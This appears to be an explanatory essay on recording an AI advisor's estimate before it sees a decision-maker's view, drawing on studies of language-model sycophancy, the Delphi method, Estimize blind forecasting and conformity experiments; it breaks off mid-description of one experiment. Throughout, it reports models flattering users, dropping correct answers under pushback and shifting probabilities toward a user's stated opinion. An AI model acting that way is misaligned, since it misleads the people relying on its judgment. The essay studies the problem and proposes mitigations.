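# Recording an AI advisor's estimate before it sees the decision-maker's view

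## The procedure and the problem it addresses

A minister preparing for a trade negotiation asks an AI advisor how likely the talks are to fail. The minister already expects failure and puts the chance at 70%. If that opinion goes in along with the question, the advisor's answer will tend to drift towards it, because language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) often agree with their users more than the evidence warrants. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The commit-first procedure is a way of consulting an AI advisor that fixes the order in which the two views appear, so that the advisor has to answer before it knows what the minister thinks. It has four steps:

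1. The advisor receives the question and the evidence, with nothing that gives away the minister's view.
2. The advisor states a probability or a recommendation, and software stores it where neither side can alter it. This is the recorded estimate.
3. The advisor sees the minister's view. This step is the reveal.
4. The advisor keeps its estimate or changes it, and gives reasons for any change.

Suppose the advisor records an estimate of 30% and then learns that the decision-maker's is 70%. It may stay at 30%, move to 70%, or settle somewhere in between. Anyone who reads the file afterwards can see the advisor's estimates from before and after the reveal, along with the explanation.

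Forensic science has a similar procedure for human examiners, called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes how an examiner first studies the fingerprint from the crime scene and notes its distinctive features, without seeing the suspect's prints. The examiner then looks at the suspect's prints, and the rules restrict later changes to the first analysis and require each one to be recorded. This guards against circular reasoning, in which somebody who already knows the suspect's print finds its features in a smudge. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because official investigators found such reasoning behind its wrong identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The minister's case is similar, except that an examiner needs the suspect's prints to do the job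 at all, while the minister's opinion might tell the advisor nothing about the talks.

### Sycophancy, then and now

In an early demonstration, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed their answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Training was probably part of the cause. Developers tune assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, and in 15,000 such pairs, whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors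 of which one people preferred.

Those models are long out of date, and the problem has since shrunk in some models but persists in others. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested models on about 11,000 prompts covering 349 factual claims. The prompts varied how far the user seemed to believe each claim but added no new evidence. Two other models estimated the probability of the claim expressed in each prompt and each reply. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, so a score of zero means the user's attitude makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the reply moves about a fifth as far as the user does. Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from +1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

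When the user set a task instead of discussing the claim, every model scored higher. The flagships ranged from +17 to +70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to +19. This matters for a government office because much of its work arrives as instructions, such as "draft the cabinet paper explaining why the talks will fail." If two prompts differ only in the user's apparent view, 30% in one and 70% in the other, a model that answers 30% to the first would answer about 41% to the second with a score of +28, and about 58% with a score of +70. The exact scores call for some caution because they shift with the choice of judging model, though the rankings barely change.

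It is less clear how much this harms decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it, but the conversations on average moved people away from that leaning. They attribute this to the useful information in the advice outweighing the flattery. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened the effect, so sycophancy did do some harm. The result is reassuring for a minister who wants to talk a problem through, but less so for one who wants a probability to put in front of colleagues, because they would use the number itself and any sycophantic shift in it would directly affect the decision.

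### Four possible orders

An advisor and a minister can exchange views in at least four orders. Three of these are commit-first, meaning the advisor answers before it sees the minister's view. The three differ in what each side sees and when.

| Order | Has the advisor seen the minister's view when it gives its first number? | Has the minister seen the advisor's number before settling on a view? | Can the advisor see its first number at the reveal? |
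|---|---|---|---|
| User first | Yes | No | No earlier number exists |
| AI first, same conversation | No | Usually | Yes |
| AI first, separate conversation | No | Depends on who holds the record | Only if someone supplies it |
| Both sealed, opened together | No | No | Only if someone supplies it |

People often tell a chatbot what they think and then ask for its reaction, an order called **user first**. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect by putting the same claim to three models as a question, a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to plain questions but much more in response to every kind of statement, and the level rose with the user's expressed certainty. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model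 was asked neutrally whether a customer was in the wrong for not tipping on a takeaway order, and it answered no in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added the opinion that the customer was in the wrong, it answered yes in 4 of 5.

If the minister speaks first, telling the advisor to disregard the minister's view may not remove its influence. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on 60 disputes between two people. Every prompt contained both sides' stories in full, and only the label showing which side was the user's changed. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B, favoured the user, even when told to ignore who was asking. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user instead. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but they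 are unnecessary if the advisor has never seen the minister's view.

The **AI first, same conversation** version needs no special software. The minister asks a neutral question, reads "30%", and replies "I would have said 70%." The advisor's own number is then part of its context, which is all the text it receives as input when it answers. The model might keep the number because it treats it as its own, or drop it as soon as the user objects. Sharma's "Are you sure?" test used this order with models from 2023, and they still abandoned correct answers, so answering first was not enough by itself to prevent this.

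In **AI first, separate conversation**, a fresh copy of the model, with no history with the minister, answers the neutral question. An official or a program keeps the answer, and the minister discusses the matter in a different conversation. Christian and Mazor tested something close to this when they showed a model the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user. Both models tested mostly adopted the copy's verdict, and their bias towards the user fell well below the level any instruction had achieved. Some bias remained, as GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

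Dubois and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. One model turned the user's statement into a question, and a second model, which saw only the question, answered it. This reduced sycophancy more than having a single model do both steps in one context, and both methods worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

**Both sealed** adds a rule that the minister must also write down a number before anyone opens either one. The reason is anchoring, the tendency of a number or answer seen beforehand to influence a later judgment. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries shifted people's product ratings more when they came before other users' reviews than when they came after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes anchoring in a model of joint decisions, but assumes it affects only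 people who saw the AI's recommendation before judging for themselves. That assumption looks too optimistic, because the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had already made a baseline assessment and still moved towards the AI's output, whether or not doing so improved their answer.

Sealing also has a drawback. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, cites earlier findings that people accept a recommendation less readily after they have made an initial decision. A minister who has written down 70% may be harder to persuade than one who has only thought it.

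### What a recorded estimate could achieve

A recorded estimate could bring three separate benefits, and evidence for one says little about the others.

The most modest benefit is that the procedure preserves an uncontaminated estimate. Even if the advisor later gives in completely, the 30% stays on file and the minister's staff can read it. This doesn't require the model to stand firm. The record is worth having only if the first answer differs from what the user would otherwise have heard, and there is good evidence that it does. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, had seven models judge posts about personal conflicts as a stranger's story, then reply to the same posts as the user's own. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgments from the first step were missing from the reply to the user.

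Recording the estimate first keeps it independent only if the question doesn't reveal the decision-maker's view. Li and colleagues point out that when users share their own experiences, a model's first response is already a response to a particular person. The question "How likely are the talks to collapse, as we all expect?" reveals the minister's view, and so would a stored memory of the minister's earlier chats.

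The bolder claim is that a model that has recorded an estimate may hold to it better when the minister pushes back. Even so, a record leaves room for other influences. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had copies of a small OpenAI model rate film reviews, then showed each copy its own rating, its partner's rating and a job title. Copies labelled "junior trainee" moved towards their partner's rating in 59% of trials, and copies labelled "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. Every copy had recorded a rating first, so the experiment does not show whether the record helped, but the title clearly mattered a great deal. This is relevant to a minister's AI advisor, which is junior to the minister by design. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar effect in three small open models, which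 followed wrong hints on medical questions more often when the supposed source was more expert.

Without a record, a reader who sees "70%" also can't tell that the advisor would have said 30% without seeing the decision-maker's view. The model's written reasoning may not help, since *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* notes that there is often no visible reasoning that would reveal the influence of the user's opinion. With a record, the reader can see the change and ask what justified it. Christian and Mazor call this a "paper trail", because when a model overruled its uninformed copy in the user's favour, the record showed that it had done so. The reader still has to scrutinise the change, since the reasons a model gives for it could be rationalisations.

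The procedure can provide some of these benefits without the others. If an advisor always gave in to the decision-maker, its first estimate would still be on record, and each change would be visible. An advisor that never changed its estimate would fully resist pressure, but it would be useless to a minister who had learned something new from the other side's chief negotiator the night before.

### Capitulation and warranted revision

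Because of that last case, a change of mind after the reveal does not prove sycophancy. Capitulation means moving further toward the user's view than the new information supports. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists something close to this as "stance instability under pressure", the reversal of a sound position because the user pushed back without new information or arguments. Warranted revision is a change in proportion to new facts, new arguments or a source's known reliability. In either case, an observer may see only that the minister disagreed and the number went up.

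Bayes' rule gives a standard for telling them apart. It is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 30% is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one outcome over another. Here the evidence is the minister's stated view, and the ratio compares how probable that view would be if the talks were going to fail with its probability if they were going to succeed. Suppose the minister is twice as likely to predict failure before talks that fail as before talks that succeed. If the minister predicts failure, the ratio is 2. The advisor's initial estimate of 30% is equivalent to odds of 0.43, so the new odds are 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, or a probability of about 46% (0.86/1.86). The advisor should raise its estimate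 to 46% and no further.

To justify a move to 70%, where the odds are 2.33, the ratio would have to be 2.33/0.43, or about 5.4. If the minister predicts failure and success equally well, a ratio of 2 means being right two times in three. A ratio of 5.4 means being right about 84% of the time, which is a high accuracy to expect from anyone's hunches about negotiations. If the minister's view adds no information, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 30%, however firmly the minister insists.

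The ratio depends on how much information the minister adds to what the advisor already had, so a good track record alone does not justify a high one. If both formed their views from the same briefing, the minister's opinion largely repeats evidence that the 30% already reflects, and the advisor should not count it twice. A report of a private conversation with the other delegation could justify a large change. The advisor should therefore respond differently to "I think it's 70%" and "I think it's 70% because their finance minister has just resigned".

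In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this distinction by asking models for a probability with no opinion attached, then with a named third party's opinion, then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. Any shift for the third party could be ordinary use of another person's view as evidence. A further shift when the opinion becomes the user's is harder to justify, because the claim is the same. They measured shifts in log-odds, each of which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In one set of results, GPT-4o-mini moved, on average, as if the user's opinion carried a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and nearly all of that shift also appeared for a third party. The small Llama 3.2 3B moved by a similar amount, about 1.7, but all of its shift came from the opinion being the user's.

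In real cases nobody knows the true ratio, so the rule works better as a check than as a formula. We can use it to ask how reliable the minister would have to be for the advisor's change to make sense, given the support available at the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) finds that models treat a user's claim partly as information. It also judges an update by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer proved correct. If the advisor jumps to 70% on the minister's say-so, the jump is unwarranted even if the talks then collapse.

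### Scoring the three answers

Outcomes do matter over a run of forecasts, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the talks fail, a 30% forecast of failure scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

| Final estimate | Score if the talks fail | Score if the talks succeed |
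|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 46% (revision with a ratio of 2) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 70% (full move to the minister's view) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The estimate that followed Bayes' rule comes second in both columns. One of the extremes will always look best in a single negotiation, so anyone who judged the advisor on one outcome would reward it either for refusing to change its estimate or for simply adopting the decision-maker's.

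Suppose the minister's view carries a ratio of 2, so that talks like these fail 46% of the time. Over many such cases, an advisor that says 46% has an average score of about 0.25 (lower is better), one that stays at 30% averages about 0.27, and one that moves to 70% averages about 0.31. Ignoring the minister therefore worsens the score slightly, and adopting the minister's figure worsens it by more than twice as much. If the minister's view carries no information, the gap widens to 0.21 for staying at 30% and 0.37 for moving to 70%. But at a ratio of 5.4, staying at 30% averages 0.37. The two errors are equally bad at a ratio of about 2.3, where the correct estimate is 50%. An advisor that never moves scores better than one that always adopts the minister's figure below that ratio, and worse above it.

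## The Delphi method and blind forecasting

Forecasters faced a version of the minister's problem long before chatbots existed. When experts meet in person, they hear each other's opinions before they have settled their own, and junior experts may keep quiet for fear of contradicting a superior. Around 1950, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed a method in which each expert answered privately and saw the others' answers only afterwards. They named it the Delphi method, after the Greek oracle.

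### The bombing estimate

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the best-known early use of the Delphi method. RAND had run the study by 1951, and according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the report stayed top secret for ten years. RAND asked seven experts to look at American industry as a Soviet planner would, pick the best targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that output had to fall to a quarter of its existing level and that the bombs were 20 kilotons each. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They all received data on production and the location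 of targets.

Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. The organisers gave the panel information about the answers and asked for new estimates, with about a week between rounds. By the fifth round the answers ranged from 167 to 360, and the median had risen from 200 to 276.

Nobody could check the result. Mukherjee points out that the experts might have agreed on a completely wrong number, and that they might have talked to each other in the weeks between rounds. The study shows that the procedure can produce agreement, as a loud chairman also can, but not that the agreed number is accurate.

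*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) sets out the procedure in more general form. In the first round, each panellist answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone the median and the interquartile range (the range containing the middle half of the answers) and invite revisions. In later rounds, anyone whose answer is far from the median has to justify it. The organisers circulate a summary of these justifications, collect and circulate counter-arguments, and ask for estimates again. Nobody learns who gave which answer. The panel doesn't have to agree, because the group's answer is the final median.

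Dalkey wanted anonymity mainly to limit the influence of dominant talkers. Studies of committees had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that people's success in swaying the group did not correlate significantly with their competence on the subject. He thought relying on a single advisor was no better, and called it "clearly fraught with danger" where the answer is largely a matter of opinion. A minister with one AI advisor is relying on a single advisor, and is also the dominant talker in their conversation.

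### Why independent errors help

The statistical case for private estimates rests on how errors combine. Suppose two forecasters are equally accurate and neither is consistently too high or too low. Call the variance of each one's errors s², which in this case is the same as the average squared error. Call the correlation between their errors r. If r is 0, one forecaster's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's, and if r is 1, they always make the same mistakes. The error of their average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is:

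(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

At r = 0.2 this comes to 0.60s², so averaging removes 40% of the error variance. At r = 0.9 it comes to 0.95s², so adding the second forecaster removes only 5%. For a panel of n equally accurate people whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation r, the formula becomes s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

| Correlation between errors | Average of two estimates | Average of ten estimates | Limit for a very large panel |
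|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50s² | 0.10s² | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60s² | 0.28s² | 0.20s² |
| 0.5 | 0.75s² | 0.55s² | 0.50s² |
| 0.9 | 0.95s² | 0.91s² | 0.90s² |

Two forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as one from a misleading briefing that the whole panel has read.

The formula holds individual accuracy fixed, but seeing other people's answers might well improve it. If discussion raised the correlation between two forecasters from 0.2 to 0.9, it would have to cut each one's error variance by about 37% for their average to be as accurate as before. Experiments are needed to determine whether discussion improves accuracy that much.

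### Accuracy or only agreement?

Delphi groups usually improve on questions whose true answers researchers can look up. Dalkey reported in 1967 that opinions typically converged over the rounds and that the median moved towards the truth more often than not. But by the second round, panellists have both received feedback and thought about the question twice, and one early RAND experiment suggests that thinking twice accounts for much of the gain. In that experiment, 23 people answered twenty factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. A control group of 11 answered the same questions, and in the second round the organisers asked them to reassess without giving them feedback or reminding them of their first answers. On all but two questions, the control group converged about as much as the group with feedback, and its second answers were about as accurate.

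Feedback kept people within the range they had been shown but did not make them noticeably more accurate. In the group that received feedback, the middle half of the second-round answers always fell inside the middle half of the first-round answers. In the control group, this happened on only thirteen of the twenty questions.

In the summer of 1967 RAND compared questionnaires with structured discussion. Ten graduate students were split into two groups of five, and each group answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others in a meeting with a set format. The organisers expected the meetings to do better, because people can share far more information by talking. The questionnaires did slightly better, but the difference was significant on only one measure. Dalkey concluded that if the discussion groups had started with anonymous guesses, the median guess would have been more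 accurate than the consensus they reached after discussing the subject. The evidence is weak, since only ten students took part. The questionnaire groups also did better in their second round than in their fourth and last, which Dalkey attributed to either tiredness or having nothing new to learn.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a larger series of experiments with students, in which feedback was more helpful and made group estimates more accurate. How far people revised depended on their distance from the group's median, as expected if they were conforming, but also on their distance from the true answer, which nobody had shown them. This suggests that people who knew something about the question were more willing to keep their estimates while others revised, which would move the median toward the true answer.

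RAND also published the harshest criticism of the method. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire techniques for everything except informal exploration. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi did better than "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose estimates are combined, in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

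That is a good record, particularly the first part. A statistical group already has all the independence the variance formula requires, so the later rounds must have improved the estimates. But a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvement was, or how much of it came from people simply reconsidering their estimates.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process* (2011), argued that anonymity removes only some of the social pressure. Panellists can still see where the majority stands, and may move towards it just because it is the majority. On this view, the reasons are the useful part of the feedback. They give forecasters something to check beyond the fact that others disagree. An experiment by Rowe and Wright in 1996 supports this. People who received the other panellists' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only numbers or no feedback, but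 the changes they made tended to be improvements.

The IDEA protocol builds on this by allowing open discussion, but only after everyone has committed to an answer. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately records a best estimate, along with the lowest and highest plausible values.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ.
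3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by taking an average.

Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements related to the Great Barrier Reef, then waited for the real values. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat those of individual members, and the second round improved both. Discussion helped partly by exposing cases where people had read the same question differently. Comparing the two rounds can't show how much the experts would have improved by thinking again on their own, so the study doesn't resolve the puzzle from RAND's control group.

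### The Estimize experiment

Estimize is a website where people forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users in one large sample were financial analysts, and the rest included students and people working in other industries. Until late 2015, users could open a page before making a forecast that showed every individual forecast so far and their average, which the site called the consensus. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) obtained records of who had opened that page.

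They first looked at what users did when they could choose whether to look at the page. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, they compared the average forecast of users who had looked with that of users who hadn't. The users who hadn't looked had the more accurate average 59% of the time, but the individual forecasts of those who had looked were more accurate in 54% of cases.

The two results can both be true because of an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

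squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Suppose a company will earn 10 cents a share, and two people independently forecast 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average forecast is 10.5, and each person is 2.5 away from it, so diversity is 6.25. The squared error of the average forecast is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. Now suppose the second person sees the 8 before answering and says 9 instead of 13. That forecast is much more accurate, and the average individual squared error drops from 6.5 to 2.5. But the average forecast is now 8.5, and its squared error has risen from 0.25 to 2.25, because both forecasts are too low and their errors no longer offset each other.

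The records alone couldn't show whether looking at the page caused the difference, since people with little information of their own might be the ones who look. So in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly selected companies, the site hid its current consensus and all other users' forecasts from randomly selected users until they had made their own forecast. These "blind" users could still see past earnings and the current Wall Street consensus, so they had plenty of shared information. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything, and dropped any pair more than 24 hours apart. This left 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

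The blind average was more accurate in 62 of the 103. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, which looks too small. If the two kinds of average were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the blind side would occur about 2% of the time, which is still decent evidence but much weaker than the reported p-value. Individual forecasts were slightly less accurate when made blind. Users who could see the other forecasts had errors about 0.2 cents a share lower, on a site where the median forecast error was around three cents.

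A pilot covering 13 companies comes closest to the commit-first procedure, because it compared the same people's forecasts before and after a reveal. Once a user submitted a blind forecast, the site restored the full page and let the user revise it. Users gave their own information roughly half as much weight in the revised forecasts as in the blind ones. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Individually, however, the blind forecasts were less accurate than the revised ones for ten of the thirteen companies.

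The blind average won ten to two, but the margins were tiny. For Apple, the two averages differed by a hundredth of a cent. The blind average's ten wins add up to about 3.2 cents a share, and so do its two losses, with nearly all of the losses coming from the drug company Gilead. In WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds*, a university news article about the study, Estimize calls the blind data "unequivocally better". The pilot does show that blind averages win more often, but there is no sign in it that they reduce the typical error in cents.

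Estimize moved all its users to blind forecasting in November 2015. Over the following year, its consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiments. Da and Huang compared the same companies in the same quarters of the year, which rules out some other explanations, but the change was not randomly assigned. The gain was smaller for companies with more than thirty forecasts.

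Users also copied the crowd more when the visible forecasts included those of influential users, meaning people whose pages others often visited. A user's past accuracy had no effect on the main measure of influence, which took account of who viewed whom. When influential users made an early mistake, it tended to remain in the final consensus. Dalkey had similarly found that panellists' ratings of their own competence generally had no significant correlation with how well they did. An advisor that gives extra weight to a minister's rank or certainty would be relying on signals that did little to identify good forecasters in either setting.

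Some evidence favors letting forecasters see other people's answers. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes a continuing debate in which some researchers expect those answers to ground a forecaster's guess and make it more accurate, while others expect herding. Estimize found both effects, and which one matters more depends on whether someone will use a single forecast or the average of many.

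### From a panel to one advisor

A minister and an AI advisor can use the private first round with little effort, and it matters most when one party has a lot of influence over the other. They can also use written feedback. The minister can send the advisor a number with reasons, and the evidence on reasons suggests that they will help more than the number.

The choice between individual and group accuracy also reappears here. Suppose the advisor and the minister are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If the advisor sees the minister's figure and moves halfway towards it, the advisor's error variance falls from s² to 0.5s², so the revision is warranted. But if the minister then averages the revised figure with their own original one, the minister's view makes up three-quarters of the result and the error variance rises to 0.625s². A minister should use the advisor's revised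 estimate if they want one best number, and the recorded estimate if they intend to combine two opinions. The file has to make clear which estimate is which. The calculation assumes that the advisor revises by the right amount, and experiments in which language models are shown a human forecast have tested that assumption.

The procedure could also include a control like RAND's. If people change their answers just because someone asks them to think again, a language model may too, so the minister's view may not cause all of the change after the reveal. To measure this, software can start a second copy of the advisor from the same recorded estimate and ask it to reconsider without seeing the minister's view. If the first copy goes from 30% to 45% after the reveal and the second goes from 30% to 40% without one, the minister's view probably accounts for only about a third of the change. This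 takes one more query, or a few dozen to average out the noise, whereas a human panel would need a second group of experts.

Anonymity is harder to reproduce. Delphi panellists don't know whose estimate they are looking at, but with only two parties the other view can only be the minister's. The software could attribute it to an unnamed analyst. That might help a good deal with some models, since in the results from Atwell and colleagues the small Llama model shifted only when the opinion belonged to the user. But an advisor that doesn't know the source can't take account of the source's reliability. Anonymity also lets panellists drop a position without embarrassment, a protection that a minister whose number is on file doesn't have.

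The biggest loss in moving from Delphi to a single AI advisor is the panel. Dalkey noted that a group's median is always at least as accurate as half its members, because members whose estimates fall on the opposite side of the median from the truth must be at least as far off. With a single advisor, the guarantee is only that the average of the advisor's and the decision-maker's estimates can't be worse than the worse of the two.

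*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a method for producing risk estimates in which a language model simulates every member of the panel. Each simulated expert has its own persona, and all of them receive the same evidence. In the first round, each expert gives an estimate and a written rationale without any feedback. The experts see an anonymous summary of the panel's answers only in later rounds. The operator can also clear the conversation between questions, which keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones but makes related estimates somewhat less consistent.

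This protects each simulated expert from the others' influence, and would protect them all from the minister's if nobody put the minister's view in the evidence. It can't make them statistically independent, because ten personas that run on one model share its training data and probably many of its mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging all ten would remove only 9% of the error variance. Averaging one model estimate with that of an equally accurate human analyst would remove 40% if their errors had a correlation of 0.2. A minister who wants a second opinion would usually do better to ask another person, or at least a model from another developer, and to get that answer before either advisor has seen the other's.

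## Two experiments on holding to a recorded answer, in people and in models

Recording an estimate preserves it, but the forecaster may still move away from it, as users in the Estimize pilot did after seeing the crowd's forecasts. Two experiments, seventy years apart, tested more directly whether recording an answer helps people or models stick to it. In the first, students wrote down an answer before three other people agreed on a wrong one. In the second, language models answered a question and then received advice, with their first answer either visible or hidden.

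### Lines, lights and a writing pad

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch and ran it with 101 psychology students at New York University. Each student picked which of three lines was the same length as another line. People who do this alone average well under one mistake. But three other people also answered, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 lines in a series. Each student did one series with the lines in view and another from memory, which gave them 24 chances to follow a wrong majority.

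In the face-to-face version, the other three were accomplices of the experimenters and announced their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, partitions separated four students, who answered by pressing buttons. Each believed that they were "Subject No. 3" and that the lights on their panel showed the others' answers, but an accomplice controlled the lights.

Some students wrote nothing down, while others wrote down their own answer in one of three ways before they saw anyone else's. The table shows how many times out of 24, on average, a student gave the majority's wrong answer.

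| What the student wrote first | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| An answer on an erasable pad, wiped after each line | 3.90 | Not tested |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet, which the student threw away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| An answer on a signed sheet, which went to the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

In the anonymous setting, students who wrote nothing followed the majority about a quarter of the time. The pad removed about a third of these errors, and the paper sheets more than three-quarters. Each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students, and the pad's effect is the least certain because it barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

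Deutsch and Gerard suggest two ways the pad could have worked, even though nobody else could ever learn what was on it. It could have stopped students from misremembering their first impression after they had seen the other answers, and writing an answer down may have made a tentative decision feel more settled. They had expected the unsigned sheet to work like the pad, since it was also private, but it worked as well as the signed one. They suspected that students felt others might see an answer in ink. Another possible reason is that the sheet kept the student's earlier answers in view, while the pad was blank again after every line.

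### Two reasons for giving way

Deutsch and Gerard wanted to separate two reasons people follow others. Normative influence is pressure to meet someone's expectations, for instance to gain approval or avoid ridicule. Informational influence is accepting what someone else says as evidence about the world. The two usually occur together, but a person can agree aloud with something they don't believe, or believe an opponent they don't want to please.

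To strengthen normative influence, they told some of the anonymous students that their group was one of twenty teams, and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students wrote nothing down, and on average they followed the wrong majority 12.47 times out of 24, more than twice as often as students who weren't in a team. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obliged to the others, and nobody outside the teams did. The prize was for accuracy, so a student who ignored their own eyes to fit in was hurting the team. The prize doesn't isolate normative influence perfectly, because it also gave teammates a reason to be careful, which could have made their answers seem like better evidence.

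The anonymous students who had no team showed informational influence. They had much less reason to seek approval, yet they still made several times as many errors as people working alone. Deutsch and Gerard compared this to someone who judges two lines by eye and then learns that a measuring or computing machine gives a different result. That person might well change their mind, and Deutsch and Gerard thought it would make little sense to call that a wish for the machine's approval.

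The distinction is close to the one between capitulation and warranted revision. An advisor that treats the minister's view as evidence should revise its estimate by the amount Bayes' rule gives. It should not revise its estimate at all to please the minister, because the minister's approval has no bearing on whether the talks will fail.

Writing down an answer also creates normative pressure from oneself. Deutsch and Gerard counted people's expectations of their own behaviour as a source of normative influence, and they saw the written answers as a way to set one normative pressure against another. In their experiment this always helped, because the majority was wrong on every trial they scored. They didn't test what would happen if the student had written down a wrong answer and the other three were right. Writing it down might then have kept the student from correcting it, so the experiment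 is good evidence that a record makes people hold to their answers more firmly, but not that it improves their judgment.

The effect held when students were less sure. They made more errors from memory than with the lines in view, but writing an answer down reduced or removed that difference. In the anonymous memory series, errors fell from 3.15 with nothing written to 0.73 with an unsigned sheet and 0.46 with a signed one. Students who began with the memory series also made more errors overall, 5.71 against 4.12. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that people who have given in once find it easier to give in again. If that is also true of language models, an advisor's first concession to a minister could make later ones more likely.

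It is less clear whether language models are subject to anything like normative pressure. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) looked at cases in which a model's private information and other people's choices pointed in opposite directions with equal strength. A rational chooser would be indifferent, while one that wanted to fit in would lean towards the others. Models favoured their private information in an investment task and a medical task, and leaned towards the others only in a legal task with the most uncertainty. The legal result is a preliminary sign of normative influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that most experiments on models use questions with correct answers, so any conformity looks like a use of information, and social pressure has been little studied.

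### A model that can't see its first answer

Researchers can hide a language model's first answer from it by leaving the answer out of its context, but they can't make a person forget an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to test how seeing its first answer affects a model. The work was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

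The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and had two turns:

1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, so the model never stated a confidence that it could see later.
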